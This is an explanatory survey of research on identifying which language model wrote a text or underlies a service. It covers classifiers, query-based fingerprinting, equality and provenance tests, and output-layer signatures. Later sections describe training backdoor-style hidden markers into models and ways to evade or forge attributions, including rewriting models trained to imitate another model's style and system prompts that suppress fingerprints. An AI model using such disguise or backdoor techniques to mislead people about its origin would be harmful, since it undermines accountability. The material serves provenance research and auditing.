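Some of these differences come from the training data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, compared six pretrained models from different developers. Pretrained models can continue a text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The best classifier identified the source of 85.0% of the texts, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Some of the tokens that helped identify models seem to reflect how the developers prepared their data. For example, the Japanese model Sarashina2 tended to produce "XXXX", which often replaces a deleted phone number or email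 address.

Suzuki and colleagues then removed this cause by training their own models on identical data. A classifier could still tell three models of different sizes apart with 55.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was 46.1% for three models that differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the order of their training data. These differences shrank with longer training, and they are too small to identify which model wrote a single text. All the models used the same tokenizer, so the experiment did not measure the tokenizer's effect. A tokenizer could in principle influence style, because it determines which text fragments a model can choose from.

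The later training that produces an assistant makes models easier to tell apart. It typically includes preference training, which adjusts a model towards replies that people or other models have rated highly. Developers use different example replies and different instructions for raters, so their assistants acquire different ways of opening a reply or laying out a list. Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on the pretrained and assistant versions of four smaller models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). It identified the right model 87.3% of the time for the pretrained versions and 96.3% for the assistants. When it saw only the formatting, it was right 38.5% of the time for the pretrained versions and 77.7% for the assistants, compared with 25% for guessing. Given only the first token of an assistant's reply, it was right about 50% of the time.

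Further fine-tuning can replace one style with another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Gemma models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, and accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Style depended much more on the fine-tuning text than on the starting weights. A match in style is therefore weak evidence that one model's weights came from another's.

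### Recognition without a classifier

Large models can now attribute text without being trained for the task, presumably because their training data includes a lot of other models' writing. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the source of each text without web access or a list of candidates.

| Model that judged the texts | Right company, texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Right company, texts from the other eight | Right exact model, all texts |
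|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three best judges gave largely the same reasons. They described GPT's texts as hedging claims and pointing out gaps in the evidence, and Claude's as treating opposing views charitably and ending quietly. They associated Gemini with piled-up adjectives, clichés and, in news articles, invented sources.

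Naming the exact model was much harder, and the judges usually named an older model from the same company. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. (It can also recognise people: it named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference.)

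### Where accuracy falls

Trained classifiers also become less accurate when new model versions appear. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on texts by one old version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama to identify only the model family. The best existing methods were over 99% accurate on new texts by the same versions, but none exceeded 72% on texts by later versions. Changing the subject matter and adding a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that gave the model a persona reduced accuracy much less, to about 95% for the best existing method. When the version, subject matter and system prompt all changed, the best was 65% accurate.

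Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, did better. It adapts a language model separately to each family's writing, then checks how well each adapted version predicts the disputed text, token by token. It limits how much any one token can count, because a few odd words could decide the result if the evidence were simply added up. Without this limit, if the Claude version gave one word a probability of 10% and the GPT version gave it 0.001%, that word would outweigh more than 180 others that each favoured GPT by 5%. ATLAS attributed 84% of texts by later versions correctly, and 74% when the subject and system prompt changed as well.

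The task the model was given affects accuracy at least as much. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from different families, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On prompts unlike those used in training, its classifier identified the model for 95% of replies that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% of replies that rewrote a given text and 39% of those that combined supplied sources. A model working from supplied material has less room for its own habits. Drafting a README from a list of facts is this kind of task, so accuracy on open-ended questions is a poor guide to how reliably a classifier can tell which model wrote a README.

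Short texts are harder to attribute too. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased replies and removed their formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy was then 22 to 27% on 50-word extracts and about 50% on complete replies. Language also affects accuracy. A classifier trained on English replies was 35% accurate on Persian ones.

Human editing is the alteration an investigator is most likely to meet, and Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover its full range. In the test closest to human editing, a model paraphrased about a third of the sentences, which reduced accuracy from 81% to 78%. Cutting words from the beginning and end of each reply reduced it to 76%. Someone editing a draft might well do both and also add new sentences.

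Closely related models are hard to tell apart, even from unedited text. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that models of the same family generally write alike. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 59.8% accurate in distinguishing four sizes of one Qwen model, compared with 25% for guessing.

### When the source is not on the list

Sun and colleagues' figure of 97.1% applies when one of five known models wrote the text. Like Burrows's Delta, their classifier always picks a candidate from its list, even if a sixth model wrote the text. They tested this by adding Microsoft's Phi-4 to the group, then training on five of the six models and testing on the sixth. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its replies to GPT-4o.

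Suppose such a classifier correctly identifies 97% of GPT-4o's replies and wrongly attributes 1% of Claude's to GPT-4o. If it attributes a disputed reply to GPT-4o, the likelihood ratio for GPT-4o over Claude is 97. The ratio for GPT-4o over Grok, which the classifier was not trained on, is only about 1.2.

Even a hundred replies may not be enough to tell whether GPT-4o wrote them. The classifier would attribute about 97 of them to GPT-4o if GPT-4o had written them and about 83 if Grok had. An investigator could measure that difference, but a newer version of GPT-4o, or the same version with an unusual system prompt, might also score 83. The problem remains with longer texts. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words and left one model at a time out of the training data. Existing methods' performance fell by up to 70% with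 plenty of training books and by up to 90% with only a few.

One remedy is to let the method reject texts that seem to come from none of the candidate models. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini, and had it reject any text that the original language model predicted better than all three adapted versions did. They tested it on two models with no reported connection to those families, Falcon3-7B-Instruct and Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct. It rejected 68% of Falcon's texts and 75% of Granite's, so the chance of wrongly attributing a single text to one of the three families was between a quarter and a third.

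Letting a large model name any source does not avoid the problem, because it still tends to name familiar companies. The three best judges in Desai and colleagues' experiment attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Those two models may have learned from Claude's outputs, since the judges pointed to some traits distinctive of Claude in their texts. The judges cited few such traits in most other texts by open-weight models that they attributed to Claude, and Desai and colleagues conclude that the judges were defaulting to a familiar name.

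### Imitation and disguise

Asking one model to write like another has a modest effect. For *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of the same documents by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. Their classifiers identified the author of 85.9% of the original summaries. The researchers then had other models rewrite each summary to pass as a chosen target's work. With existing prompting methods, the classifiers attributed at most 33% of the rewrites to the target, compared with 25% by chance. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Bitton and others in which a group of classifiers kept its precision when models were told to mimic a style.

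A model trained for the purpose was much more effective. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, that never had access to the classifiers. The classifiers attributed 61% of its rewrites to the chosen target on average, and 70% for news stories. By an automatic measure, its rewrites were about as faithful to the source documents as those from the better prompting methods. Claude was the hardest model to imitate, but the difficulty depended heavily on the material, with success rates of 70% for news and 5% for scientific papers.

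Ordinary rewriting is better at hiding the source of a text than at faking another one. Two published rewriting programs made the classifiers miss the true author of 61 to 66% of the summaries, but the classifiers attributed only 20 to 23% of the results to the chosen target. Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a much smaller effect, probably in large part because they had trained their classifier on paraphrased text and Yuan and colleagues had not. Training on paraphrases is therefore a plausible defence against simple disguise, at least if the investigator can guess the kind of rewriting used.

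Yuan and colleagues tested another defence, adding a category to the classifiers. Their rewriting model was a version of Google's Gemma. Its success on news fell from 70% to 41% when a larger Gemma model was added as a fifth category, and to 48% when a Qwen model was added instead. Adding a category for human writing made no difference. They then trained the rewriting model further to disguise summaries that Gemma had written. Even with Gemma among the categories, 68% of those summaries passed as the work of the chosen commercial model.

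### Texts from unreleased or leaked models

Someone who wants to pass off a text as the work of an unreleased Claude model can simply ask a released Claude model to write it. A judge such as Opus 5.5 would probably attribute that text to Anthropic about as often as it would a genuine one, so the attribution does little to distinguish a real leak from this kind of hoax (the likelihood ratio is about 1). It is evidence against a hoax written with GPT or Gemini.

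A mismatch is more informative than a match. Opus 5.5 named the wrong company, or none, for about 2% of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and it did well even on two models released after it. If it attributes a supposed Claude text to OpenAI, the likelihood ratio in favour of a GPT model over a Claude model is at least 44. This assumes that nobody has rewritten the text and that the new model still writes like its predecessors.

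An outsider would need verified samples of an unreleased model's writing to show that a text came from that model rather than from a released relative, and usually there are none. They might find that the text is unlike anything the released models normally produce, but an unusual system prompt, fine-tuning or a human editor could have the same effect.

Anyone can generate as much text as they like from a leaked model such as Miqu, but a match is hard to interpret because distillation could also produce one. Liu and colleagues recommend treating this kind of attribution as probabilistic evidence, not proof.

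The developer of an unreleased model is in a better position, because it can calculate the probability its own model assigns to each token of the disputed text. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) used such probabilities to test whether a set of code samples came from a particular model. The test reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 but needed about 2,000 samples, far more than a README and a few screenshots would provide.

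## Identifying a model by putting questions to it

An investigator who can query a suspect model can choose what it writes about and repeat a question as often as the budget allows. This solves two problems with attributing a stray README, which is short and may be the wrong kind of text. The investigator still can't see the weights or any instructions the operator has added.

### What a service gives away

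The simplest approach is to ask the model what it is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tried this on many models, and only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Others wrongly named another developer or its model. OpenChat 3.5 answered "ChatGPT", Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered "DeepMind", and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered "GPT-4", although the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi". The usual cause is training text that contains other models' replies, most often OpenAI's. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

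An anonymous model called Hunter Alpha shows how far such clues can mislead. It appeared on March 11, 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. TechCentral reported speculation that it was an early version of DeepSeek V4, an unreleased model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When Reuters questioned it, the model replied that it was Chinese and that its training data ran to May 2025, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave, but it did not name its developer. Its profile page listed a trillion weights and room for a million tokens at once, which matched press reports about V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought its reasoning style was the strongest sign, because that is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs benchmark tests, thought it was probably not V4, because its token handling and apparent architecture differed from DeepSeek's existing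 models.

Ozkul was right. On March 18 Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, runs the team that made it. Most of the clues would have been nearly as likely if any other leading Chinese company had built the model, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. Reasoning style might have pointed more specifically to DeepSeek, but models can pick up a style from training text. In February, another anonymous model on OpenRouter, Pony Alpha, had also turned out to belong to a Chinese company other than DeepSeek, Zhipu.

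Outsiders can often check token evidence like Ozkul's. Many services report how many tokens each request used, because they charge by the token. An investigator can send unusual strings and compare the counts with those from known tokenizers. Pasquini and colleagues also suggest using "glitch tokens", though they did not test how reliable these are. Such tokens were rare in the model's training data, and the model handles them strangely. Some older ChatGPT models, for example, could not repeat a certain Reddit username. A mismatch between tokenizers is stronger evidence than a match, because developers can easily borrow another model's tokenizer.

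Sometimes the operator's software reveals which model it uses. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. VentureBeat reported that a developer called Fynn inspected the traffic between the tool and Cursor's servers and found the model's internal name, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of further training. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot staff also tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's.

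An internal name like this is strong evidence because the people who chose it did not expect outsiders to read it and had no reason to lie. Error messages can leak names in the same way. But such a name is little evidence of how much of the original model is left. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base model.

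### Eight questions and a classifier

LLMmap uses eight questions instead of one and interprets the replies with a classifier. The replies needn't be true. If Phi-3-mini consistently answers "GPT-4" when asked which model it is, and related models don't, that answer helps to identify it.

A good question draws different replies from different models, but similar replies from the same model whatever its system prompt and settings. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidates and searched for a small set that worked well together. Some ask about the model's maker or training data. Others make a harmful request, because models refuse in characteristic words, or mix several languages. The method then has four steps:

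1. Run each of 42 known models in 75 simulated applications, which differ in their system prompts and in how much randomness they allow. Some also supply documents or tell the model to reason step by step.
2. Ask the eight questions in each application, and convert every question and reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. Train a small neural network to name the model from these numbers.
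4. Put the same questions to the suspect and give the replies to the network.

The network identified the correct model 95.3% of the time, on average, in applications whose system prompts were not in its training data. Three questions were enough to reach 90% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest for Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because the network confused it with closely related models such as Smaug, another company's fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B.

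A second version of LLMmap turns the eight replies into a signature of 384 numbers and finds the closest signature in a database. Anyone can add models to the database without retraining the network. This version was 91% accurate for models it had been trained on and 81% accurate for models added later. Another classifier detects whether the suspect is missing from the database, with an accuracy of about 82%.

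DuFFin, a method from 2025, adapts the idea to derived models. It trains a network to give a model and its known descendants similar signatures. It also compares the models' answers to a set of factual questions, because a descendant is likely to repeat some of its parent's mistakes.

### Prompts made for one model

Other methods tailor their prompts to a single reference model. The investigator needs that model's weights so that an automatic search can work out how each change to a prompt would affect the reply. The search does not change the model, so it works on models that are already public, whereas an owner has to train secret responses into a model before releasing it.

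TRAP, which Martin Gubri and others published in 2024, asks a model for a random number and adds a string of characters that looks like gibberish. A search adjusts this string until the reference model replies with a number chosen in advance, such as 314. Another model would pick that number only about once in a thousand tries. Gubri and colleagues reported that TRAP recognised the reference model over 95% of the time, with a false positive rate under 0.2%. ProFLingo, from the same year, puts gibberish in front of easy questions so that the reference model gives particular wrong answers, then counts how many of these the suspect model repeats.

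Further training can easily disturb an exact reply. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, therefore look for something weaker, a preference between two words. Their method, LLMPrint, works like this:

1. Choose 300 pairs of words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog".
2. For each pair, write a prompt that asks for a random word and ends in 20 adjustable tokens. Adjust these until the reference model slightly prefers the first word and is unlikely to produce any word outside the pair.
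3. Send each prompt to the suspect 100 times and count which of the two words comes first more often. If the service returns token probabilities, one request per prompt is enough.
4. Calculate the agreement A, the share of the 300 prompts on which the suspect and the reference model prefer the same word.
5. Calculate the same figure for 13 unrelated models, and take its mean μ and standard deviation σ.

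The suspect counts as a descendant if

A ≥ μ + 1.64σ

If the agreement of unrelated models follows a normal distribution, about 5% of them will pass this threshold by chance.

The preference in step 2 has to be slight because a prompt that makes "cat" overwhelmingly likely in one model will often do the same in others. The search therefore minimises a quantity with three parts:

−log sigmoid(a − b) + 0.5 × |a − b| + a penalty for likely words outside the pair

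Here a and b are the model's scores for the two words, and the sigmoid function converts the gap between them into a number from 0 to 1. The first part rewards a lead for the first word and the second part penalizes a large gap, so together they keep the two scores close. When Hu and colleagues used a single target word instead of a pair, the test flagged 86% of unrelated models.

Descendants agreed with the reference model on about 60% of prompts on average, and unrelated models on only 14.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If the 13 calibration models were similar to these unrelated models, the threshold would be 14.3 + 1.64 × 7.5 = 26.6%. (Random guessing would give 50% agreement, and Hu and colleagues don't explain why unrelated models disagree so often.)

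LLMPrint was tested on 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized models derived from five base models. The table shows the share of these descendants that LLMPrint recognised and, for each base model, the method's highest false positive rate in the four tests.

| Base model | Fine-tuned, with token probabilities | Quantized, with token probabilities | Fine-tuned, text only | Quantized, text only | Highest false positive rate |
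|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.6% | 87.5% | 94.4% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 90.3% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 88.9% | 0.6% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 96.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 0.5% |

LLMPrint also recognised 64 of 70 merged models that had Llama 3 8B as one parent. The false positive rates are less reassuring than they look because the unrelated models in each test all descended from the other four base models, so several hundred of them amount to something closer to four independent comparisons. The rate also depends on the settings, and it rose to 9.3% in one test when Hu and colleagues sent each prompt 200 times instead of 100.

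They attribute most of the missed descendants to damage during later training. The fine-tuned Mistral models that LLMPrint missed had lost about 20 percentage points on a general knowledge test. That explanation is weaker for Llama 3, where the descendants missed in the text-only test had lost only 7 points on average.

### Comparing whole distributions of replies

A customer who pays for Llama 3 may want to know whether the provider is running exactly that model. A few matching replies can't settle this, because a slightly altered model will often give the same reply. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many random replies from the service with many from the original weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that for every prompt the service gives each possible reply with the same probability as the original.

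The statistic they recommend is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy. It counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character or token, and then asks whether replies from one source match each other better than they match replies from the other:

distance = average matches within the original's replies + average matches within the service's replies − 2 × average matches between the two

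Suppose an investigator sends the same prompt twice to the original model and twice to the service. The original replies "we went to town" and "we went to work", and the service replies "she went to bed" and "she walked to town". If we compare words instead of characters, the original's two replies match in three positions and the service's two replies match in two. Pairing each of the original's replies with each of the service's gives four pairs, which match in 2, 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.75. The distance is 3 + 2 − 2 × 1.75 = 1.5.

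To find out whether 1.5 is large, the investigator can pool the four replies and split them into two pairs in every possible way. There are three possible splits. The real one gives a distance of 1.5, and the other two give 0 and −1.5. If the null hypothesis were true, each split would be equally likely to be the real one, so a distance as large as 1.5 would occur one time in three. This p-value of 0.33 is no reason to suspect the service, but four replies are far too few for the test to be informative.

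Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with about ten replies per prompt from each source. At a 5% false positive rate, the test typically detected quantization or a text watermark 77% of the time. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected a switch to a different model, except within the Llama family. For instance, it missed about a quarter of switches between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

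Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one company, in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. By the same measure of distance, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies varied less than the original's, which could be due to different sampling settings rather than a different model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and Gao and colleagues disclose that Percy Liang co-founded that company.

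Customers have more reason to suspect unofficial resellers, known as shadow APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited several of them with both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing, and reports that the models one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's by both methods. The equality test had a 5% threshold, so about one in 20 comparisons would fail by chance even if the reseller's model were genuine. But the test rejected both models on two sets of questions, and LLMmap's results agreed, so chance is a poor explanation. Passing the test would not have proved that the reseller's models were genuine, because the test covers only the prompts the auditors used.

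### Testing for a parent

A derived model should fail an equality test, so a test for descent needs a different null hypothesis. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena proposed one in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send each model thousands of short random prompts that have no obvious continuation and record only the most probable next token. They measure the similarity of two models as the share of prompts on which these tokens agree.

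Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the investigator needs a baseline. Control models provide it. They resemble the alleged parent in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect is no more similar to the alleged parent than to that control. The investigator concludes that the suspect descends from the alleged parent only if the test rejects this hypothesis for every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

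Suppose the suspect's answers match the alleged parent's on 46% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 40%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is 2.7 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.003. The tester would conclude that the suspect descends from the alleged parent. With 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.2, which is too high to support that conclusion.

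The researchers tried this on over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90% of the true relationships, and 90 to 95% of the parents it named were correct. When they specified the alleged parent in advance, almost every positive result was correct. Choosing prompts on which known models disagree reduced the number needed to about 500.

More prompts did not make positive results more reliable, and on one benchmark the share that were correct fell from 95% with 500 prompts to 92% with 2,000. Extra prompts let the test detect smaller similarities, some of which come from shared training data or a shared specialism instead of descent. The p-value does not reflect this, because it accounts only for random variation in the choice of prompts.

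The choice of controls matters even more. Two independently developed medical models may answer alike, and if the controls are all general chatbots, one can look like the other's parent. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the positive results on the more varied benchmark were correct.

### What token probabilities add

The earlier tests need fewer requests if token probabilities are available. LLMPrint needs 300 requests with them and 30,000 without. If a service returns enough of these probabilities, they can also reveal the shape of the model's output layer.

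*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that a model can be identified by the ellipsoid, a many-dimensional ellipse, on which its token scores lie. Just before choosing a token, the model has a list of d numbers, where d is typically several thousand. It rescales this list to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a d-dimensional sphere. The output layer then converts the list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and this conversion stretches and rotates the sphere into the ellipsoid.

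Take a toy model with a list of two numbers, x and y, a vocabulary of three tokens, and scores of 2x, y and x + y. Rescaling ensures that x² + y² = 1. The scores must then obey two rules:

- third score = first score ÷ 2 + second score
- (first score ÷ 2)² + (second score)² = 1

The scores 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4 satisfy both. The scores 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5 satisfy the first but not the second, where the sum is 1.25, so this model can't have produced them. A real model has the same two kinds of rule with far more numbers. Services return the logarithms of probabilities instead of scores, but a simple correction accounts for this.

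Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from four open-weight models and an earlier snapshot of one of them. Each output was several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it than to any other, even when comparing two snapshots of the same model. A single generation step is enough to identify the model, and the person checking doesn't need to know the prompt.

A forger can learn rules of the first kind from about d outputs, but the second kind requires about d²/2, or 8.4 million for a model with d = 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's smallest available model, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. The forger would then have to fit the ellipsoid, which takes time proportional to d⁶ and, by a rough extrapolation, would take thousands of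 years for the largest of the three models.

Nobody has proved that a shortcut around this protection is impossible, and a forger could assemble a false text from genuine outputs saved earlier. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate its ellipsoid directly, so the signature of an open-weight model is easy to forge.

Access is the larger obstacle. The person checking needs the parameters of the output layer and the probabilities of thousands of tokens at one step. For a closed model, getting the parameters usually requires the owner's help. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that returned token probabilities. It did so for only a few models, and getting enough probabilities required a workaround.

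### The same model or a descendant

The ellipsoid identifies one exact model, and changing the relevant weights changes the ellipsoid. A mismatch therefore rules out an unmodified copy but not a descendant. The same is true of Model Equality Testing. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 should fail an equality test against Llama 3 but pass a test for descent from it.

An honest provider can also fail an equality test without changing the model's weights. A hidden system prompt or a different randomness setting changes the distribution of replies, so the null hypothesis of equal distributions is false even though the model is the same. *Stemma* avoids this problem by defining two services as related if they run the same model or one derived from it, whatever their settings.

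Methods that are good at identifying a known model can be bad at identifying the parent of a derived one. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap's published network on 22 suspect models. The network ranked the true parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11. Hu and colleagues gave LLMmap an easier task, with five possible parents. LLMmap recognised 79% of the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, with a false positive rate of 8%, but only 33% of the quantized versions, with a false positive rate of 56%.

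In the same comparison, TRAP recognised 60% of the fine-tuned versions and wrongly flagged 50% of the unrelated models, so a match had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Hu and colleagues point out that exact replies are fragile, which explains the missed fine-tuned versions but not the false matches. The false matches were hundreds of times more common than Gubri and colleagues had reported. Hu and colleagues were comparing TRAP with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

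Tests for descent are most likely to miss models that have had a lot of further training. Composer 2 might be one, since Cursor says most of the computing went into Cursor's own training. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so an outsider could have used them to build LLMPrint prompts and sent these to Composer 2. A match would have been good evidence that Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5, but a failure to match would have been little evidence against it.

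Two models can also match because they share an ancestor. In January 2024 an outsider could, in principle, have built prompts from Miqu's public weights and put them to Mistral-Medium. Even a clear match would not have shown that either model came from the other, because Mistral had made Miqu from Llama 2 and might have made Mistral-Medium from Llama 2 as well. The outsider would have needed to put the same prompts to Llama 2 and to other models derived from it. If those had matched just as well, the result would have been evidence only of shared ancestry.

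## Hidden markers planted before release

The methods so far look for features that a model already has, but an owner can also plant a fingerprint before release. It usually consists of several markers, each a secret prompt paired with a reply that other models are very unlikely to give. To check a suspect model, the owner sends the prompts and looks for the replies, so black-box access is enough.

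Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor, and mostly study it as a way to sabotage models. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues used one to test who owns a chatbot. They wrote ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and paired them all with the same reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog. They then trained a 13-billion-weight model on these pairs in under a minute, mixing in 50 ordinary instructions so that it wouldn't forget how to answer normally.

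The first version that worked through text replies alone made the models noticeably worse at standard tests. After further fine-tuning, 10 of the 11 models gave the secret reply to only 32 to 44% of the prompts. When the prompts were laid out as a normal conversation, 11 of 12 fine-tuned models gave the secret reply to every prompt. But an operator can easily block prompts that look like gibberish, and anyone who learns the one shared reply can filter it out. The method also doesn't stop someone from finding an odd answer in another person's model and claiming to have planted it, so Xu and colleagues had to rely on a trusted third party.

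### Chain & Hash

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), three Microsoft researchers, addressed false claims in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. Their method uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but the numbers look random, and there is no practical way to work backwards from a chosen number to a text. The method has six steps:

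1. Choose ten secret questions. These can be strings of ten random tokens, or sensible questions that users would rarely ask.
2. List 256 candidate replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, compute the hash of that question together with the full list of questions and the full list of replies. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the reply.
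4. Train the model to give each question its selected reply, under many different system prompts and with a few random tokens before and after the question. Include other questions, some on similar topics, with the model's original answers.
5. To check a suspect, ask it the ten questions and count how many of its answers begin with the selected reply. Two are enough for a match.
6. To prove the match to others, show them the questions, the replies and the hash function, so that they can repeat steps 3 and 5.

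If the hash for the first question ends in 47, for example, the model must learn to answer that question with reply number 47. Changing a single word in the tenth question would change all ten hashes, and the first question would almost certainly get a different reply. So neither the owner nor someone who wants the replies to fit another company's model can choose them directly.

The varied system prompts in step 4 matter because whoever runs a stolen model chooses its system prompt. When Russinovich and colleagues left them out of the training, an instruction to talk like a pirate stopped all three assistant models they tested from giving the secret replies. Instructional Fingerprinting had the same weakness in their test, where an instruction to be courteous lowered the probability of its reply to less than 4%. When they trained with varied system prompts, the selected replies to random-token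 questions kept a probability above 99% under all seven instructions they tried, and those to natural questions averaged 83%.

They also fine-tuned a marked Llama 3 8B, first on general instructions and then on medical conversations. Before fine-tuning, asking the questions once was enough to be 99% sure of getting two correct replies. After both stages, it took between 2 and 35 rounds of questions, depending on the system prompt and the type of question. One case took 270 rounds after the first stage alone.

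### How often replies match by chance

Suppose the suspect has nothing to do with the owner's model. The hash picks one of 256 replies for each question, so the chance that it picks the one the suspect happens to give is at most about 1 in 256. This is true whatever the suspect's habits are. A model that answers "Sure" to everything matches only where the hash happened to select "Sure". The probability of exactly k matches in n questions is then

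P(k) = C(n, k) × (1/256)^k × (255/256)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. For ten questions, adding up the terms gives:

| Matches required | Probability of at least that many by chance | Expected false matches among 3 million unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 26 | 115,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 143,000 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 in 4.4 billion | 0.0007 |
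| 10 | 1 in 1.2 × 10²⁴ | practically none |

Real models usually give a reply that isn't on the list. Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave the selected reply with a probability below 1 in 1,000, which puts the false positive rate for two matches at no more than about 1 in 22,000.

The main advantage of planted markers is that the owner can calculate the false-positive rate in advance, without testing thousands of unrelated models, and set the threshold accordingly. Two matches are plenty when checking a single suspect but too few when scanning all of Hugging Face, where five would be safer. If a copy of the owner's model still gives each selected reply 90% of the time, it would fall short of five matches only about once in 7,000 checks.

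The calculation assumes that the claimant fixed the questions before seeing the suspect's answers. A dishonest claimant could collect a model's answers to a stock of questions, put those answers on the list of replies, and then try different sets of questions until one produced two matches. This would take about 1,500 tries on average, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Russinovich and colleagues describe forgery as computationally infeasible, but their figure is for matching all ten replies, and their rule requires only two. A higher threshold or a dated commitment to the questions would help.

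### Thousands of markers

To prove a match in public, the owner must reveal all ten questions, because nobody can recompute any of the hashes without the full set. Other operators can then block those questions, so an owner who expects many disputes needs many markers. But each marker requires the model to learn a response it would not otherwise give.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) tried to fit as many fingerprints as possible into one model. Their prompts are natural English, 16 tokens long and written by a language model, so an operator can't easily tell them from ordinary requests. The reply is normally a single token, chosen to be unlikely enough that other models wouldn't give it, but likely enough after the prompt that teaching it to the model doesn't require large changes to the weights.

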